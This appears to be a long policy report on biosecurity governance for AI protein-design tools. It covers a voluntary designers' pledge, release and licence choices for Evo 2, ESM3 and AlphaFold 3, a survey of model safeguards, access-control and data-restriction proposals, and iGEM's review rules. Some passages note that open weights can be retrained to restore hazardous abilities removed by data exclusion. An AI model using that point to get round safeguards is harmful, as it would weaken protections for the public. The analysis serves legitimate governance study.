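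The pledge also allows each signatory to carry out all ten commitments in ways "that are appropriate for them". This makes sense for a group that includes both university biochemists and company executives, but it gives anyone accused of a breach an easy defence.

### Individual signatures, open release and no enforcement

Scientists signed as individuals, and UW Medicine stresses that a signature does not imply endorsement by the signer's institution. Individuals can commit immediately, without waiting for a university's lawyers or a company's board, and their commitment still applies when they change jobs.

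The pledge's signatories often don't control the decisions they have made promises about. A university's purchasing office may choose the DNA supplier. A company that employs a signatory usually owns the model and decides whether to release it. Microsoft, Merck and Ginkgo Bioworks all employ signatories, but the pledge places no duty on the companies.

The drafters also ask developers to start from the principle of scientific openness when deciding whether to release a model, and to limit access only if they have identified a meaningful risk that they cannot resolve. They add that nobody should exaggerate risks as an excuse for secrecy.

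Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) give the fullest defence of this position in *Response to NIST Request for Information*, a public comment by members of Rosetta Commons. Other scientists cannot reproduce a result without the code and the model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training. Much academic work also involves altering a model's internal parts, which is impossible if the developer offers the model only through a website. Small university groups may be unable to run a system for vetting users, so a rule requiring one could leave their models unavailable to everybody.

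Curtis and colleagues also report a suspicion that companies invoke biosecurity to protect commercial interests. Google DeepMind withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, a model that predicts the effects of mutations in human proteins, citing safety, but some researchers doubted that safety was the only reason. Their doubts grew in 2024, when the company published AlphaFold 3 without its code and then, after an open letter of protest, promised to release the weights within six months.

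These are good reasons for openness in general, but the default gives developers an incentive to test less. A developer who barely tests a model will find few risks, and under this rule will have the strongest case for releasing it. Mistakes are also permanent, because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. Some developers leave data on viruses out of a model's training, but other people can add the data later if they are public, as Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University points out in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026).

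Open release is easier to defend if DNA screening stops dangerous designs from being made. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the supporters, took this view furthest. In a post quoted by DailyAI, he proposed regulating synthesis machines and their built-in software, but not AI research. This approach relies heavily on screening, which many suppliers still do not do.

The organisers told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce the commitments. No professional body has authority over protein designers in more than 20 countries, and fewer people would have signed a pledge that carried penalties. Haydon called implementation "the next and most important step" and expected researchers to work closely with funders, publishers and policymakers, who can attach conditions to money, publication and permits.

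The pledge has no enforcement and relies on reputation, yet its text does not provide for complaints, investigations or the removal of a signatory's name. A signatory who bought DNA from a supplier that did not screen orders would probably stay on the list, because nobody is responsible for checking.

Better records could make some checks possible. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a log that would follow a design from one software tool to the next. Each entry would contain a digital fingerprint of the previous one to reveal any later change, and a key tied to the user's hardware would sign the record. A DNA supplier could then see how a customer arrived at a sequence. Berke and colleagues consider the technology mature. They see greater obstacles elsewhere: no organisation exists to run the system, the burden on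 laboratories would be unequal, and too few people are available to review the logs. They suggest that groups of DNA suppliers start with a voluntary trial.

### What happened after the launch

Rosetta Commons did much of the early follow-up. In May 2024 it appointed Curtis as its first biosecurity fellow, with money from its software licences and from Sentinel Bio. His job was to study the benefits and risks of the community's tools and to bring protein designers together with policy specialists (Rosetta Commons, 2024).

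In November 2024, Curtis and colleagues surveyed members of the consortium. Between 48 and 54 people answered each question, about three-quarters of them attendees of a conference in Copenhagen, so the sample was small, mostly European and self-selected. About half had seen at least one publication whose safety or security implications concerned them. Respondents were widely divided over whether such concerns ever justify limiting access to a design tool, and most did not believe developers' stated justifications for doing so.

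Most respondents also felt confident that they could evaluate the biosecurity risks of their own work. When asked how they had done so, some described checking individual proteins, such as for toxicity or allergy risk, but nobody described assessing an AI model. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that many respondents may have been users of such models rather than developers. Even so, the promise to keep evaluating software depends on developers knowing how to do it, and the survey provides little evidence that they do.

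In its December 2024 public comment to the US AI Safety Institute, the group explained why the task is hard. Chatbot developers can test whether a model refuses a harmful request, but a protein-design model receives sequences and atomic coordinates, which do not reveal the user's purpose, and a model that withheld correct answers would fail at its scientific job. The tools also differ too much for a single test to suit them all. The computing power used in training, which was the measure in Biden's order, does not reliably indicate danger either, because some very capable specialist models can be trained in minutes on an ordinary laptop.

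Curtis and colleagues knew of four teams that had tried to assess or reduce the risks of their own models, including the developers of Evo and ESM3. The four teams used different methods, and all began their evaluations after training their models. None had decided beforehand what result would lead them to withhold their model. Evo's developers chose to leave some viral data out of its training before the pledge existed, so the pledge cannot have prompted that choice. Nine months after the pledge's launch, the community had no shared method for carrying out its main commitment on AI models. Curtis and colleagues asked the government to help researchers assess risks before they build a model, and suggested that funders give priority to applicants who do so.

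In February 2026, according to Newsmax, more than 100 researchers endorsed a paper in *Science* warning that developers sometimes release new biological AI models "without conducting basic safety assessments". The warning was about the field as a whole and does not show that any signatory broke the pledge.

In January 2025, Rosetta Commons, CEPI and others held a workshop in Washington on putting the commitments into practice. About 40 people attended in person and about 80 more took part, apparently online. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) describes a presentation of the pledge followed by four sessions, which covered the changing biosecurity landscape, pandemic preparedness, regulation at the point where digital designs become physical, and ways to implement the commitments. The evening before, public talks introduced policy professionals to protein design.

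Five of the pledge's drafters helped write the workshop report, which appeared that June. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) recommends action in three areas: DNA screening that can cope with AI-designed sequences, study of the risks and benefits of design tools, and lasting forums where scientists and policy specialists can meet. All three develop promises that signatories had already made, but none would establish whether signatories were keeping those promises.

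Lynda Stuart, another of the drafters, co-chaired a US National Academies study on AI and biosecurity that also came out in 2025. The study included some of the assessment the pledge calls for, but through an established advisory body and at the request of a government sponsor, the Department of Defense.

Some of the follow-up has since faded. Rosetta Commons (2025) advertised for a second biosecurity fellow in June 2025 but does not seem to have announced an appointment. By late 2026, the organisers had apparently not revised the commitments, opened a reporting channel or started the regular, secure meetings that signatories had promised. The January 2025 workshop came closest to such a meeting.

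No one has published an audit of the signatories either. The nearest thing to outside monitoring is the *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, a public list of the precautions that developers have taken with particular tools, last updated in July 2025. For AlphaFold 3, for example, it records expert consultation, tests for dual-use risk and a requirement that users log in. It does not track who signed the pledge, so a reader would have to match signatories to tools, and even then could not learn where they buy DNA.

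Funders have made more use of the text. CEPI says that its biosecurity practices for AI tools are based on the pledge. It has also adopted a biosecurity policy for the organisations it funds. CEPI planned to start with new awardees and then add the policy to its code for outside partners in mid-2026, according to its *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight*. Researchers who ignore such terms risk losing funding, as with the NIH Guidelines after Asilomar.

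Some of the pledge's backers now want more than voluntary rules. Baker signed the June 2026 letter asking Congress to make DNA screening mandatory, The Decoder reports. That October, Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official who supported the pledge, argued that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action before a crisis, as well as voluntary safeguards (*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, 2026).

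### Newcomers and the "gray zone"

A pledge that depends on reputation works best on people who need the respect of their colleagues. Senior protein designers need that respect because colleagues review their papers and grant applications and recommend their students for jobs. AI is bringing many people into protein design who do not depend on the field in this way.

*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, calls some of these newcomers "gray zone" actors. They include hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and new companies without the staff or equipment to manage biological hazards. They work with dangerous materials outside or at the edges of the usual safety and security procedures, and their intentions are harmless or unclear. GovAI expects AI to increase their numbers and so the overall risk of accidents. Many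 of them may never have heard of the pledge, and most would not qualify to sign it.

In 2024, Curtis and colleagues thought chatbots were unlikely to make much difference to a knowledgeable or determined person. They cited a test in which GPT-4 mostly repeated existing Rosetta software tutorials, with mistakes. That evidence is out of date, because Claude has since designed working binding proteins by itself. A newcomer may therefore no longer need the months of training in which students also learn the field's expectations.

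Defenders of the pledge can reply that norms reach far beyond the people who sign them. Training has already spread them on a small scale. Gray and Curtis wrote a biosecurity teaching module that Johns Hopkins University used in its undergraduate and graduate protein design courses, where students discussed the community's values and wrote essays on them. Journals could ask authors where they bought their DNA, as the drafters suggested, and employers could add the same requirement to their purchasing rules. A young scientist might then follow the norm for years without knowing that it came from a pledge.

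This reply is convincing for people who enter the field through a university or an established company, but much weaker for those in GovAI's gray zone. A hobbyist does not take a graduate course, and a start-up that keeps its methods secret does not need to publish in a journal. One teaching module at one university is also only an early step.

GovAI proposes relying instead on organisations that newcomers cannot easily avoid. It wants developers to require proof of biosafety arrangements before giving anyone access to the riskiest biological AI models. Insurers, investors and grant-makers would check safety standards before offering cover or money. GovAI also proposes a central register of accidents and near misses, and rules for automated laboratories that specify when an experiment must stop for review. Newcomers would face these requirements whether or not they cared about their reputation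 among protein designers. A self-funded group using freely downloadable models could still avoid most of these requirements.

The signatories have some influence over newcomers because they write much of the software newcomers use. They could require users to identify themselves or accept conditions before downloading a powerful model. But they have promised to make open release the default, and once they publish a model's weights, they have little control over who uses it.

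## Release decisions and licence terms for biological AI models

A developer influences how people use a biological AI model mostly through decisions it makes before release. It can assess the risk by consulting biosecurity specialists or testing what the model can do, as signatories of the protein designers' pledge promised. It can leave hazardous data out of the training set. It can keep the weights private and let people use the model only through a website or a programming interface (API), or send the weights only to users it has checked. It can also attach terms of use to whatever it releases.

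Chan and colleagues argue that safety depends mostly on such outside controls for biological AI models, which, unlike chatbots, cannot refuse a request. The developers of Evo 2, ESM3 and AlphaFold 3 have combined these controls in very different ways.

### Evo 2: open except for some of its training data

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in California, released the AI model Evo 2 in February 2025 with Stanford University, Nvidia and other partners. They trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life, but left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants.

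The team then checked whether leaving out the data had worked. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report that the model predicted these viruses' genomes poorly, and that its scores for mutations in human viruses' proteins were unrelated to the mutations' measured effects. When testers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were essentially random.

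The team published everything else, including the weights, the code and the training data, under an open-source licence. Such licences by definition do not restrict what people use the software for, so the Arc Institute has no contractual claim against someone who misuses Evo 2. Anyone can also alter the weights after release, so excluding data from training is not a lasting barrier.

Brixi and colleagues say their precautions align with the protein designers' commitments, which is some of the clearest evidence that developers have used the pledge. The pledge may have encouraged the fuller testing, but it did not prompt the data exclusion, which began with the first Evo. The team also worked with specialists who had published warnings about open biological models after the first Evo appeared. Some of them became co-authors of the Evo 2 paper, which gave them influence over the safeguards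 but made them less independent judges of the result.

### ESM3: a strict licence that did not last

The start-up EvolutionaryScale developed ESM3, a model that designs proteins. The company's chief scientist, Alex Rives, was one of the pledge's drafters. EvolutionaryScale offered the model in three sizes through an API but published the weights of only the smallest. For that open version, it removed data on viruses and on some proteins found in organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

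The open version's original licence, EvolutionaryScale's *Community License Agreement*, banned all commercial use, any use in drug discovery, and the use of outputs to train similar models. These bans mostly protected EvolutionaryScale's business. Anyone who shared the model had to pass on the agreement too. New York law governed the contract, so the company could have sued a user there. For further limits on use, the licence referred to EvolutionaryScale's separate *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), which the company could change at any time.

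The team has since moved to Biohub, a non-profit research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026). Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* now lists the open weights under an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter or sell the model if they keep the copyright notice. The data exclusions remain, but the old licence's bans do not apply to someone who downloads the model today.

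Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids people to use its services to reconstruct sequences of concern or to do research related to biological weapons. It also forbids attempts to get around safety controls. Biohub may monitor use and can suspend or end a violator's access. Losing access is a penalty for people who depend on Biohub's servers, but it doesn't prevent anyone from running a downloaded copy of ESM3.

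### AlphaFold 3: weights on request

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, in May 2024. They did not release the code and weights until 11 November (The Decoder, *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*, 2024). Anyone can download the code, but researchers have to apply for the weights.

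Google DeepMind's request form for the *AlphaFold 3* weights asks for the applicant's name, country, organisation and work email address. Google decides at its sole discretion and aims to reply within two to three business days. Successful applicants may use the weights only for non-commercial work. They may not share them outside their organisation or use the model's output to train a similar model. Each file contains a unique identifier linked to the application, and Google may keep records of who downloaded what to investigate violations.

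Google can therefore enforce its terms much more easily than the developers of Evo 2 or ESM3. If a copy leaked, the company could trace it to the person who requested it. But it cannot see what an approved researcher does with the model on a university's computers. The conditions the form highlights also concern commerce and copying more than biological misuse, which helps explain why some researchers suspected that Google was cautious for commercial reasons.

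Users without the weights can run the model on Google's web server, where the company can also control the input. *Protein Set Transformer*, which describes a model trained on viral genomes, notes that the server does not allow predictions for certain viral proteins.

| Model | What the developer withheld | Main terms | Who could enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Training data on viruses that infect eukaryotes | Open-source licence with no limits on purpose | Nobody, as far as misuse is concerned |
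| ESM3, open version | The two larger models, virus data and some data on listed pathogens | At first no commercial use, drug discovery or training of similar models; now an MIT licence | EvolutionaryScale under the first licence; now nobody, as far as misuse is concerned |
| AlphaFold 3 | Weights, except from approved applicants, and predictions for some viral proteins on the server | Non-commercial use, no sharing outside the organisation, no training of similar models | Google, which knows who received each copy |

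### How a licence differs from a pledge

Signatories of a pledge make promises about their own conduct, whereas a licence is a contract in which the developer sets conditions that users accept in exchange for the model. If a user breaks the conditions, the developer can end the licence and ask a court for damages or an order to stop. On Abbott and colleagues' scales, a licence scores high on obligation and gives real authority to a third party, the court. It is still soft law in one respect, because a private company writes the rules and can drop them at any time, as happened with ESM3.

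A developer can enforce a licence only against a known user whose breach somebody notices. Someone who obtains a leaked copy never agreed to the licence, so the developer would need another legal claim, such as copyright, and how copyright applies to model weights is unsettled. Someone who privately uses the model for a forbidden purpose leaves little evidence. Even if the developer catches a user, the sanction may depend on that user's cooperation. EvolutionaryScale's *Cambrian Open License Agreement*, a later contract that covered the code for ESM3 but not its weights, required users to delete the software once the company ended their licence, but the company had no obvious way to check that they had.

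The developer also has to want to enforce the licence. A company has a financial reason to sue a competitor that sells its model, but gains little from suing a hobbyist who ignores a safety clause. Outsiders worried about a breach usually cannot sue on the company's behalf. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited, and concludes that legal terms offer little practical security once weights are public.

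Licences influence people who intend to behave well, even without the threat of a lawsuit. Boston University gives its researchers step-by-step instructions for requesting their own copies of the AlphaFold 3 weights, and tells them to answer "No" when the form asks whether they will give colleagues access. University lawyers and computing staff turn terms of use into local procedures, so a safety clause could reach thousands of researchers who have never heard of the protein designers' pledge, though it would not stop someone prepared to lie on the request form.

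### How many models have safeguards?

Evo 2, ESM3 and AlphaFold 3 are unusual in having any safeguards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, surveyed biology models in 2026 for the funder Sentinel Bio. Its researchers found about 34,000 candidate papers in academic databases and preprint servers, then used language models to discard irrelevant ones and extract details from the rest. The resulting database has 1,196 models released since September 2024. Staff reviewed 72 notable models by hand. AI annotated the other 1,124, and staff checked only the annotations that reported a safeguard.

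| Practice | Share of all 1,196 models | Frontier language models' share of those reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% | 60% |
| Tests for risky capabilities before release | 2.3% | 68% |
| Any documented safeguard | 3.2% | More than half |

The database includes frontier language models because people use them for biology. Of these models, 95% have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models in the database. Developers of frontier language models now treat risk assessment before release as standard practice, usually under company safety frameworks.

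The 1.4% in Epoch's summary covers every model in the database that is not a frontier language model, not just the notable ones, although the summary gives it in the same sentence as a figure for notable models. The published percentages imply that about 38 models have safeguards. Of these, 21 are frontier language models, and the other 17 make up 1.4% of the roughly 1,174 remaining models in the database. Safeguards are somewhat more common among notable biological models. If all the frontier language models count as notable, about four of the remaining 50 notable models have safeguards, or 8%.

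The two groups also differ in the safeguards they have. Among frontier language models with safeguards, 95% have filters on requests or answers during use and 62% have restricted access. Among the roughly 17 other models with safeguards, only 6% have filters during use, while 65% had safety techniques applied after training and 35% (about six models) had hazardous data removed from their training data.

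In an earlier Epoch count in 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards in fewer than 3% of more than 360 biology models. The two samples are too different to show a trend, but neither suggests that safeguards have become normal practice.

### What the percentages leave out

A low rate of safeguards is worrying only for models that could do serious harm. Epoch did not rate how dangerous each model was, so its published results do not give the most useful figure, the share of high-risk models that have safeguards. Nearly half of the database is tools for engineering proteins or designing small molecules, such as drugs. Many of these may present no meaningful risk, and formally assessing each one would waste a small academic group's time. Models that predict the properties of pathogens are a smaller category but matter more for biosecurity.

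The survey's researchers may also have missed some precautions, because they worked mainly from papers and a developer might describe terms or access checks only on a website. They checked the safeguards the AI found, but not every paper in which it found none. They also excluded papers they would have had to buy individually, and had little information about models that drug companies keep in-house. But they did not test whether the safeguards they counted worked, so the true share of well-protected models could be lower than 3.2%.

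Epoch did not count a developer's opinion that the risk was low as a safeguard. This is reasonable, but it applies a yes-or-no test to something that varies by degree. Protein Set Transformer's developers judged their model to be low risk for several reasons, including that only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. Readers can check and dispute that argument, so it is more useful than saying nothing about risk. But the developers were assessing their own model, and apparently no outsider had to agree before they released it.

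Many biological AI models can no longer be recalled, according to Epoch's figures on openness. About 23% of the models have open weights, 58% have open code for running them, and 46% have open training data. Only 3.8% are available solely through an API. About one in five was adapted from an existing model. The most common base is ESM-2, a predecessor of ESM3, from which 58 other models were adapted. A few developers' release decisions therefore affect a large part of the field, and better practice at a dozen organisations might achieve more than a rule for all 1,196 models.

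### Guardrails, identity checks and shared statements

NTI has proposed two kinds of protection for biological design tools: guardrails built into the tool, such as leaving out hazardous training data or blocking dangerous outputs, and managed access for tools that need closer control. The two work best together because guardrails last longer if users cannot alter the model. Chan and colleagues describe an experimental way to lock open weights so that retraining restores hazardous abilities less effectively. If it proves reliable, developers could publish weights with less risk, but it is too early to base a release policy on it.

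*Beyond the Binary* recommends keeping most systems open and using verified access only for models that exceed a defined safety threshold but are still valuable to science. Under verified access, credentialed researchers could download the weights. This would preserve much of what open-science advocates want, since approved users could still study and modify the models.

The most detailed plan for checking users borrows from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify their clients and watch for suspicious transactions. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that software cannot yet reliably predict whether a new protein is dangerous, so developers should pay more attention to who is designing it. They propose three layers of checks:

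1. A university, company or other research institution vouches for each user, and the organisation hosting the model decides which institutions to trust.
2. Software compares the model's outputs with known hazards, and a person reviews any that do not fit the user's stated purpose.
3. The host looks for unusual patterns in each user's activity over time.

Feldman and colleagues give the example of a flu vaccine researcher whose designs resemble viral proteins. The software would flag them, but a reviewer would see that they fit the project. The same designs from someone who claimed to study mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells, would lead to closer investigation.

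Hosts could adopt the plan voluntarily through their terms of service. The main penalty would be loss of access, for the user and potentially for an institution that repeatedly vouched for bad users. Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share lists of people they have excluded, so that those people cannot move to another host. DNA suppliers have the same problem with buyers they refuse. A shared list would also need a way to challenge mistakes, since a wrongly listed scientist could lose access to much of the field's software at once.

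This plan suits models that are available only through a host, and few biological models are. It could work for a powerful new model whose developer has not yet published the weights, but not for Evo 2, whose weights are already public. It would also make access harder for independent researchers and for scientists at institutions the host does not know. Feldman and colleagues would let a recognised institution sponsor outsiders, which would help those who have contacts at one. The hobbyists and small start-ups in GovAI's "gray zone" might not find a sponsor, and some would use open models instead.

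A much less demanding proposal is to help developers explain the precautions they took. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, which two volunteers announced in October 2025, reproduces the wording of roughly 10 to 20 developers' statements. A developer who knows that a tool has dual uses but not how to write about them can use these examples as a template. In one, AlphaFold 3's developers say they consulted more than 50 specialists.

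Shared templates would make statements easier to compare and omissions easier to spot. A journal could ask for one with each submission, much as journals ask about conflicts of interest. Developers could copy a reassuring paragraph and do nothing else, so a good template would require facts that someone could check, such as which data the developer excluded, who tested the model and what result would have stopped its release.

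### Can voluntary evaluation stand alone?

In the 2024 *Science* essay *AI and biosecurity: The need for governance*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues argued that developers' voluntary commitments to evaluate biological models are important but not enough on their own. They wanted national governments to set mandatory rules for advanced models, to keep the models from contributing substantially to dangers such as new or enhanced pandemic pathogens.

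Evo 2 shows why even a good voluntary evaluation may not be enough. Its developers consulted specialists, tested the model and published the results, but they also chose the tests and decided what counted as a pass. A less careful team could skip all of this without breaking any rule. Epoch's survey suggests that most teams do, although many may have had nothing dangerous to test.

The argument for rules is stronger because open weights cannot be recalled. A mandatory evaluation after release would come too late to influence the most important decision, whether to release the weights. *The time window before biological AI spreads* proposes governing the "embargo window", the period before a model with dual-use abilities becomes widely available. It recommends that evaluators consider what the model might be able to do with additional data as well as what it can do when tested.

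The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American research network, and advocates of open science reply that regulators lack good thresholds for deciding which models to cover, and that rules would burden research. The first objection is well founded. The most familiar threshold is the computing power used in training, which Curtis and colleagues consider a poor guide to danger. Epoch's findings support them. The figures that developers reported ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations, and Epoch thinks that progress in biological AI depends more on the availability and quality of data than on computing power. A high threshold could therefore miss a small but dangerous specialist model, while a low one would burden hundreds of harmless projects.

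The costs would fall mainly on universities, which produce most of the published models and rarely have a compliance department. But this objection is weaker against a rule that covers only a few models. An outside evaluation would be a modest expense for a project as large as Evo 2, and a government could pay for it when the developer is a small laboratory. It is difficult, however, to write a rule that identifies those few models in advance.

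### Restricting the data instead of the model

Some of the same people have since proposed a different threshold, based on data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to how much each type could help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities. More than 100 researchers had endorsed data controls at the 2025 Asilomar meeting, but the meeting's statements lacked a scale of risks and precautions, which this scheme provides.

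| Level | Type of data | Proposed control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None, though providers may monitor use |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect people | Approval for each use |
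| 4 | Data on variants with enhanced traits, from virus families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance and the strictest security |

At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a secure computing environment. They would send their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY already works this way with health records in England. The weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay in the secure environment.

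Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn the levels into precise rules. They reject self-regulation entirely, because the people who oversee research are often too close to it to judge its risks objectively. They also criticise existing American rules for covering only institutions that accept federal money. Their rules would also bind privately funded scientists, but would guarantee everyone a quick decision and an appeal to an independent body. The board would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak, when rapid sharing saves lives.

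The scheme also offers something to advocates of open science, because developers could publish more models openly if fewer people could obtain the hazardous data they had left out and add it back. But it would cover only newly created data, and a great deal of virus data is already public. It also assumes that models cannot become dangerous without laboratory measurements of what viruses do. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses will spread or survive, and say they would have to revise the levels if this approach proved powerful enough.

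Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules, since scientists can send open data anywhere. If Congress is slow to act, they want NIH to write a first version of the rules, as it did for recombinant DNA after Asilomar. NIH could do that fairly quickly through its grant terms, but the rules would then not cover privately funded laboratories, which is the gap they most want to close.

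## Conduct rules in competitions and research grants

People who enter a competition must accept its rules, show the organisers what they are working on, and leave if they break the rules badly enough. People who write a pledge have no such power over those who sign it. In its ethics statement, EBRC tells researchers in engineering biology to follow its principles if they want to remain in "good-standing in the community", but it describes no way of deciding who has lost that standing. Competition organisers make this kind of decision when they disqualify a team, and research funders can make it with much more money at stake.

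### How iGEM reviews student projects

The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM) began as a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2003 (*Meeting report*). Student teams now spend most of a year on their own synthetic biology project and present it each October at the Grand Jamboree in Paris. More than 400 teams took part in 2025, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *The International Genetically Engineered Machines (iGEM)* (2026).

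iGEM's *Judging Handbook* (2025) lists four rules of conduct: uphold iGEM's values, be intellectually honest, treat everyone with respect, and consider cultural context. In iGEM's *Rules of Conduct* (2021), the first rule was to prevent harm. That is no longer one of the four, but every team must still follow separate safety rules and policies. A Responsible Conduct Committee investigates alleged misconduct in confidence, and a Safety and Security Committee reviews the projects themselves.

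The amount of review depends on the risk. An older iGEM summary describes three levels. Some activities are prohibited, including experiments on people, work with dangerous pathogens and the release of engineered organisms into the environment. Others, such as work with animals or with parts from unusual organisms, get close scrutiny. Most teams use only common laboratory organisms and parts on a "White List" and face lighter oversight.

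iGEM's *Safety Forms* (2021) requires teams to submit a Check-In Form before acquiring any organism or part outside the White List, and a separate form for some animal work. Every team also completed a general safety form in June that season and again in October, when a supervisor had to sign it. According to the 2025 handbook, the committee reviews each team's final form, and anyone can then read it online.

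In 2025 iGEM tightened the rules for high school teams, which must now stay within the White List. This rules out animals, human samples, almost all spore-forming fungi, and any organism that requires more than the most basic level of laboratory containment.

In 2021, a team that broke the rules of conduct could lose its eligibility for awards or its place in the competition, and a safety breach could lead to immediate disqualification. Teams could not use ignorance of the rules as an excuse. The Public Health Agency of Canada, whose Centre for Biosecurity has a seat on the safety committee, reports that committee members follow up on problems flagged by judges at the Jamboree and apply "appropriate disciplinary actions". Disqualification is mild compared with legal penalties, but students would lose the public reward for a year's work.

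iGEM has adapted less to AI. Its 2025 competition had a category for software and AI projects, yet the handbook's guidance on safety and conduct sets no specific duty for AI tools. Organisms, parts and laboratory activities trigger the approval process, so a team that trained a protein-design model and did no laboratory work might have nothing to seek approval for. A more general duty would still apply. Teams must consider whether the techniques or knowledge they develop could be misused, "no matter how remotely", and be willing to change the project or develop countermeasures. Judges assess this under the heading of "human practices", meaning the project's wider consequences. But they do most of their judging in the weeks before the Jamboree, when the team has already built its model.

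The *International Rules for Pre-Collegiate Research* (2026), written by organisers of school science fairs, require students to cite any AI they use and forbid them to have generative AI write their research plan, abstract or poster. These AI requirements are meant to protect honest authorship and do not address misuse.

### The gene drive that reviewers missed

A gene drive is a genetic element that more offspring inherit than normal, so it can spread through a whole population. Scientists hope to use gene drives against malarial mosquitoes, but the effects of a mistake could cross borders and last for generations. *iGEM and Gene Drives* (Millett, Alexanian and colleagues, 2022) describes how a student team surprised the organizers of the iGEM competition with a gene drive. The account is candid, though Millett and Alexanian both worked on safety at iGEM.

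In 2016 iGEM's safety committee had discussed gene drives but thought it had several years to write a policy. But 11 months after a key paper showed that a drive could work in yeast, a team from the University of Minnesota was trying to build one. A certified biosafety professional reviewed the students' completed safety form and flagged nothing, probably because few people in that profession had heard of gene drives. The university's biosafety office did not know about the project, and iGEM found out when the students arrived to present it.

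The project caused no harm. The students had only some of the components working, they had planned a second drive to reverse the first, and leading researchers did not consider the work dangerous. iGEM still counted it as a near miss. Committee members drafted a policy at that Jamboree and published it about four months later, in February 2017.

Under the policy, a team may not work on a gene drive without a special exception. To get one, it must convince the committee that the work is safe, follow published laboratory safeguards, and join a call with outside experts, including an experienced gene drive researcher and a current or former regulator. Suppliers must screen any DNA the team orders. A team that conceals such work can be disqualified.

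Three teams declared gene drive projects in 2017 and three more in 2018, but the committee found that none of the six was building one. It had defined gene drives by what they do so that the definition would not go out of date, but students found the wording confusing. The wording was revised for the 2019 season, and no team declared a gene drive between then and the publication of the case study.

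This record may mean that the policy worked, or that it put students off a legitimate field of research. Millett and colleagues accept that the extra paperwork may have discouraged teams. They also acknowledge that many teams do not know the rules or do not follow them, so someone may have built a drive without declaring it. iGEM therefore also looks for undeclared work, mainly by reading each team's project website.

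The gene drive figures are unusual because iGEM does not seem to publish yearly totals of approvals, refusals or disqualifications. Reviewers must have a heavy workload. If 400 teams each file a safety form twice, that makes 800 forms to read in a season, plus any requests for special approval.

Reviewers also disagree about the risks of the projects they read. For *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025), researchers at Stanford University and iGEM recruited 18 experienced reviewers and 49 recent iGEM participants. Each person independently assessed up to four real iGEM projects, using questions adapted from US government guidance. The experienced reviewers' risk ratings for two projects spanned four points of a five-point scale. They also disagreed about what iGEM should do about the risks. They estimated that anywhere from 3% to 100% of today's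 synthetic biology could count as "dual-use research of concern", the government's term for work that others could easily turn to serious harm.

A committee that discusses each case may be more consistent than individuals working alone, but a team's chance of approval probably still depends on who reads its form. Even so, iGEM's reviewers check projects that the law does not cover. American policy would not have required formal review of any of the four projects, because none involved a listed pathogen, toxin or type of experiment.

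### What protein design contests ask of entrants

In a protein design contest, people design proteins on a computer, and the organisers make the most promising ones and measure how well they work. Two such contests in 2024 had much less extensive conduct rules than iGEM.

Liberum Biotech ran a protein design competition with Rosetta Commons, the consortium whose March 2024 meeting saw the launch of the protein designers' pledge. Teams had to improve TEV protease, a plant virus enzyme that laboratories use to cut proteins at a chosen point. Liberum Biotech's *Protein Design Games (Winter 2024)* (2024) offered places for up to eight teams and a $5,000 prize.

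Adaptyv Bio, a Swiss company that tests proteins for customers, ran a much larger contest to design proteins that bind EGFR, a human receptor that cancer drugs often target. *Crowdsourced Protein Design* reports that entrants submitted more than 1,800 designs over two rounds and that Adaptyv made and tested 601 of them.

| | iGEM | Liberum and Rosetta Commons (2024) | Adaptyv Bio (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
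| Permitted work | Any project within the White List; university teams can seek approval for more | Versions or replacements of one enzyme, TEV protease | Proteins that bind one receptor, EGFR |
| Safety screening of entries | Committee reviews every team's safety form | None stated | None stated |
| Publication | Project websites and reviewed safety forms are public | All entries enter the public domain | All test results are public |
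| Entrants' duties on misuse | Identify and manage risks, and get approval for work outside the White List | Confirm that designs are "bio-safe" and that nobody has made the target toxic or pathogenic | None stated |
| Penalties for misuse | Loss of awards or disqualification | None stated | None stated |

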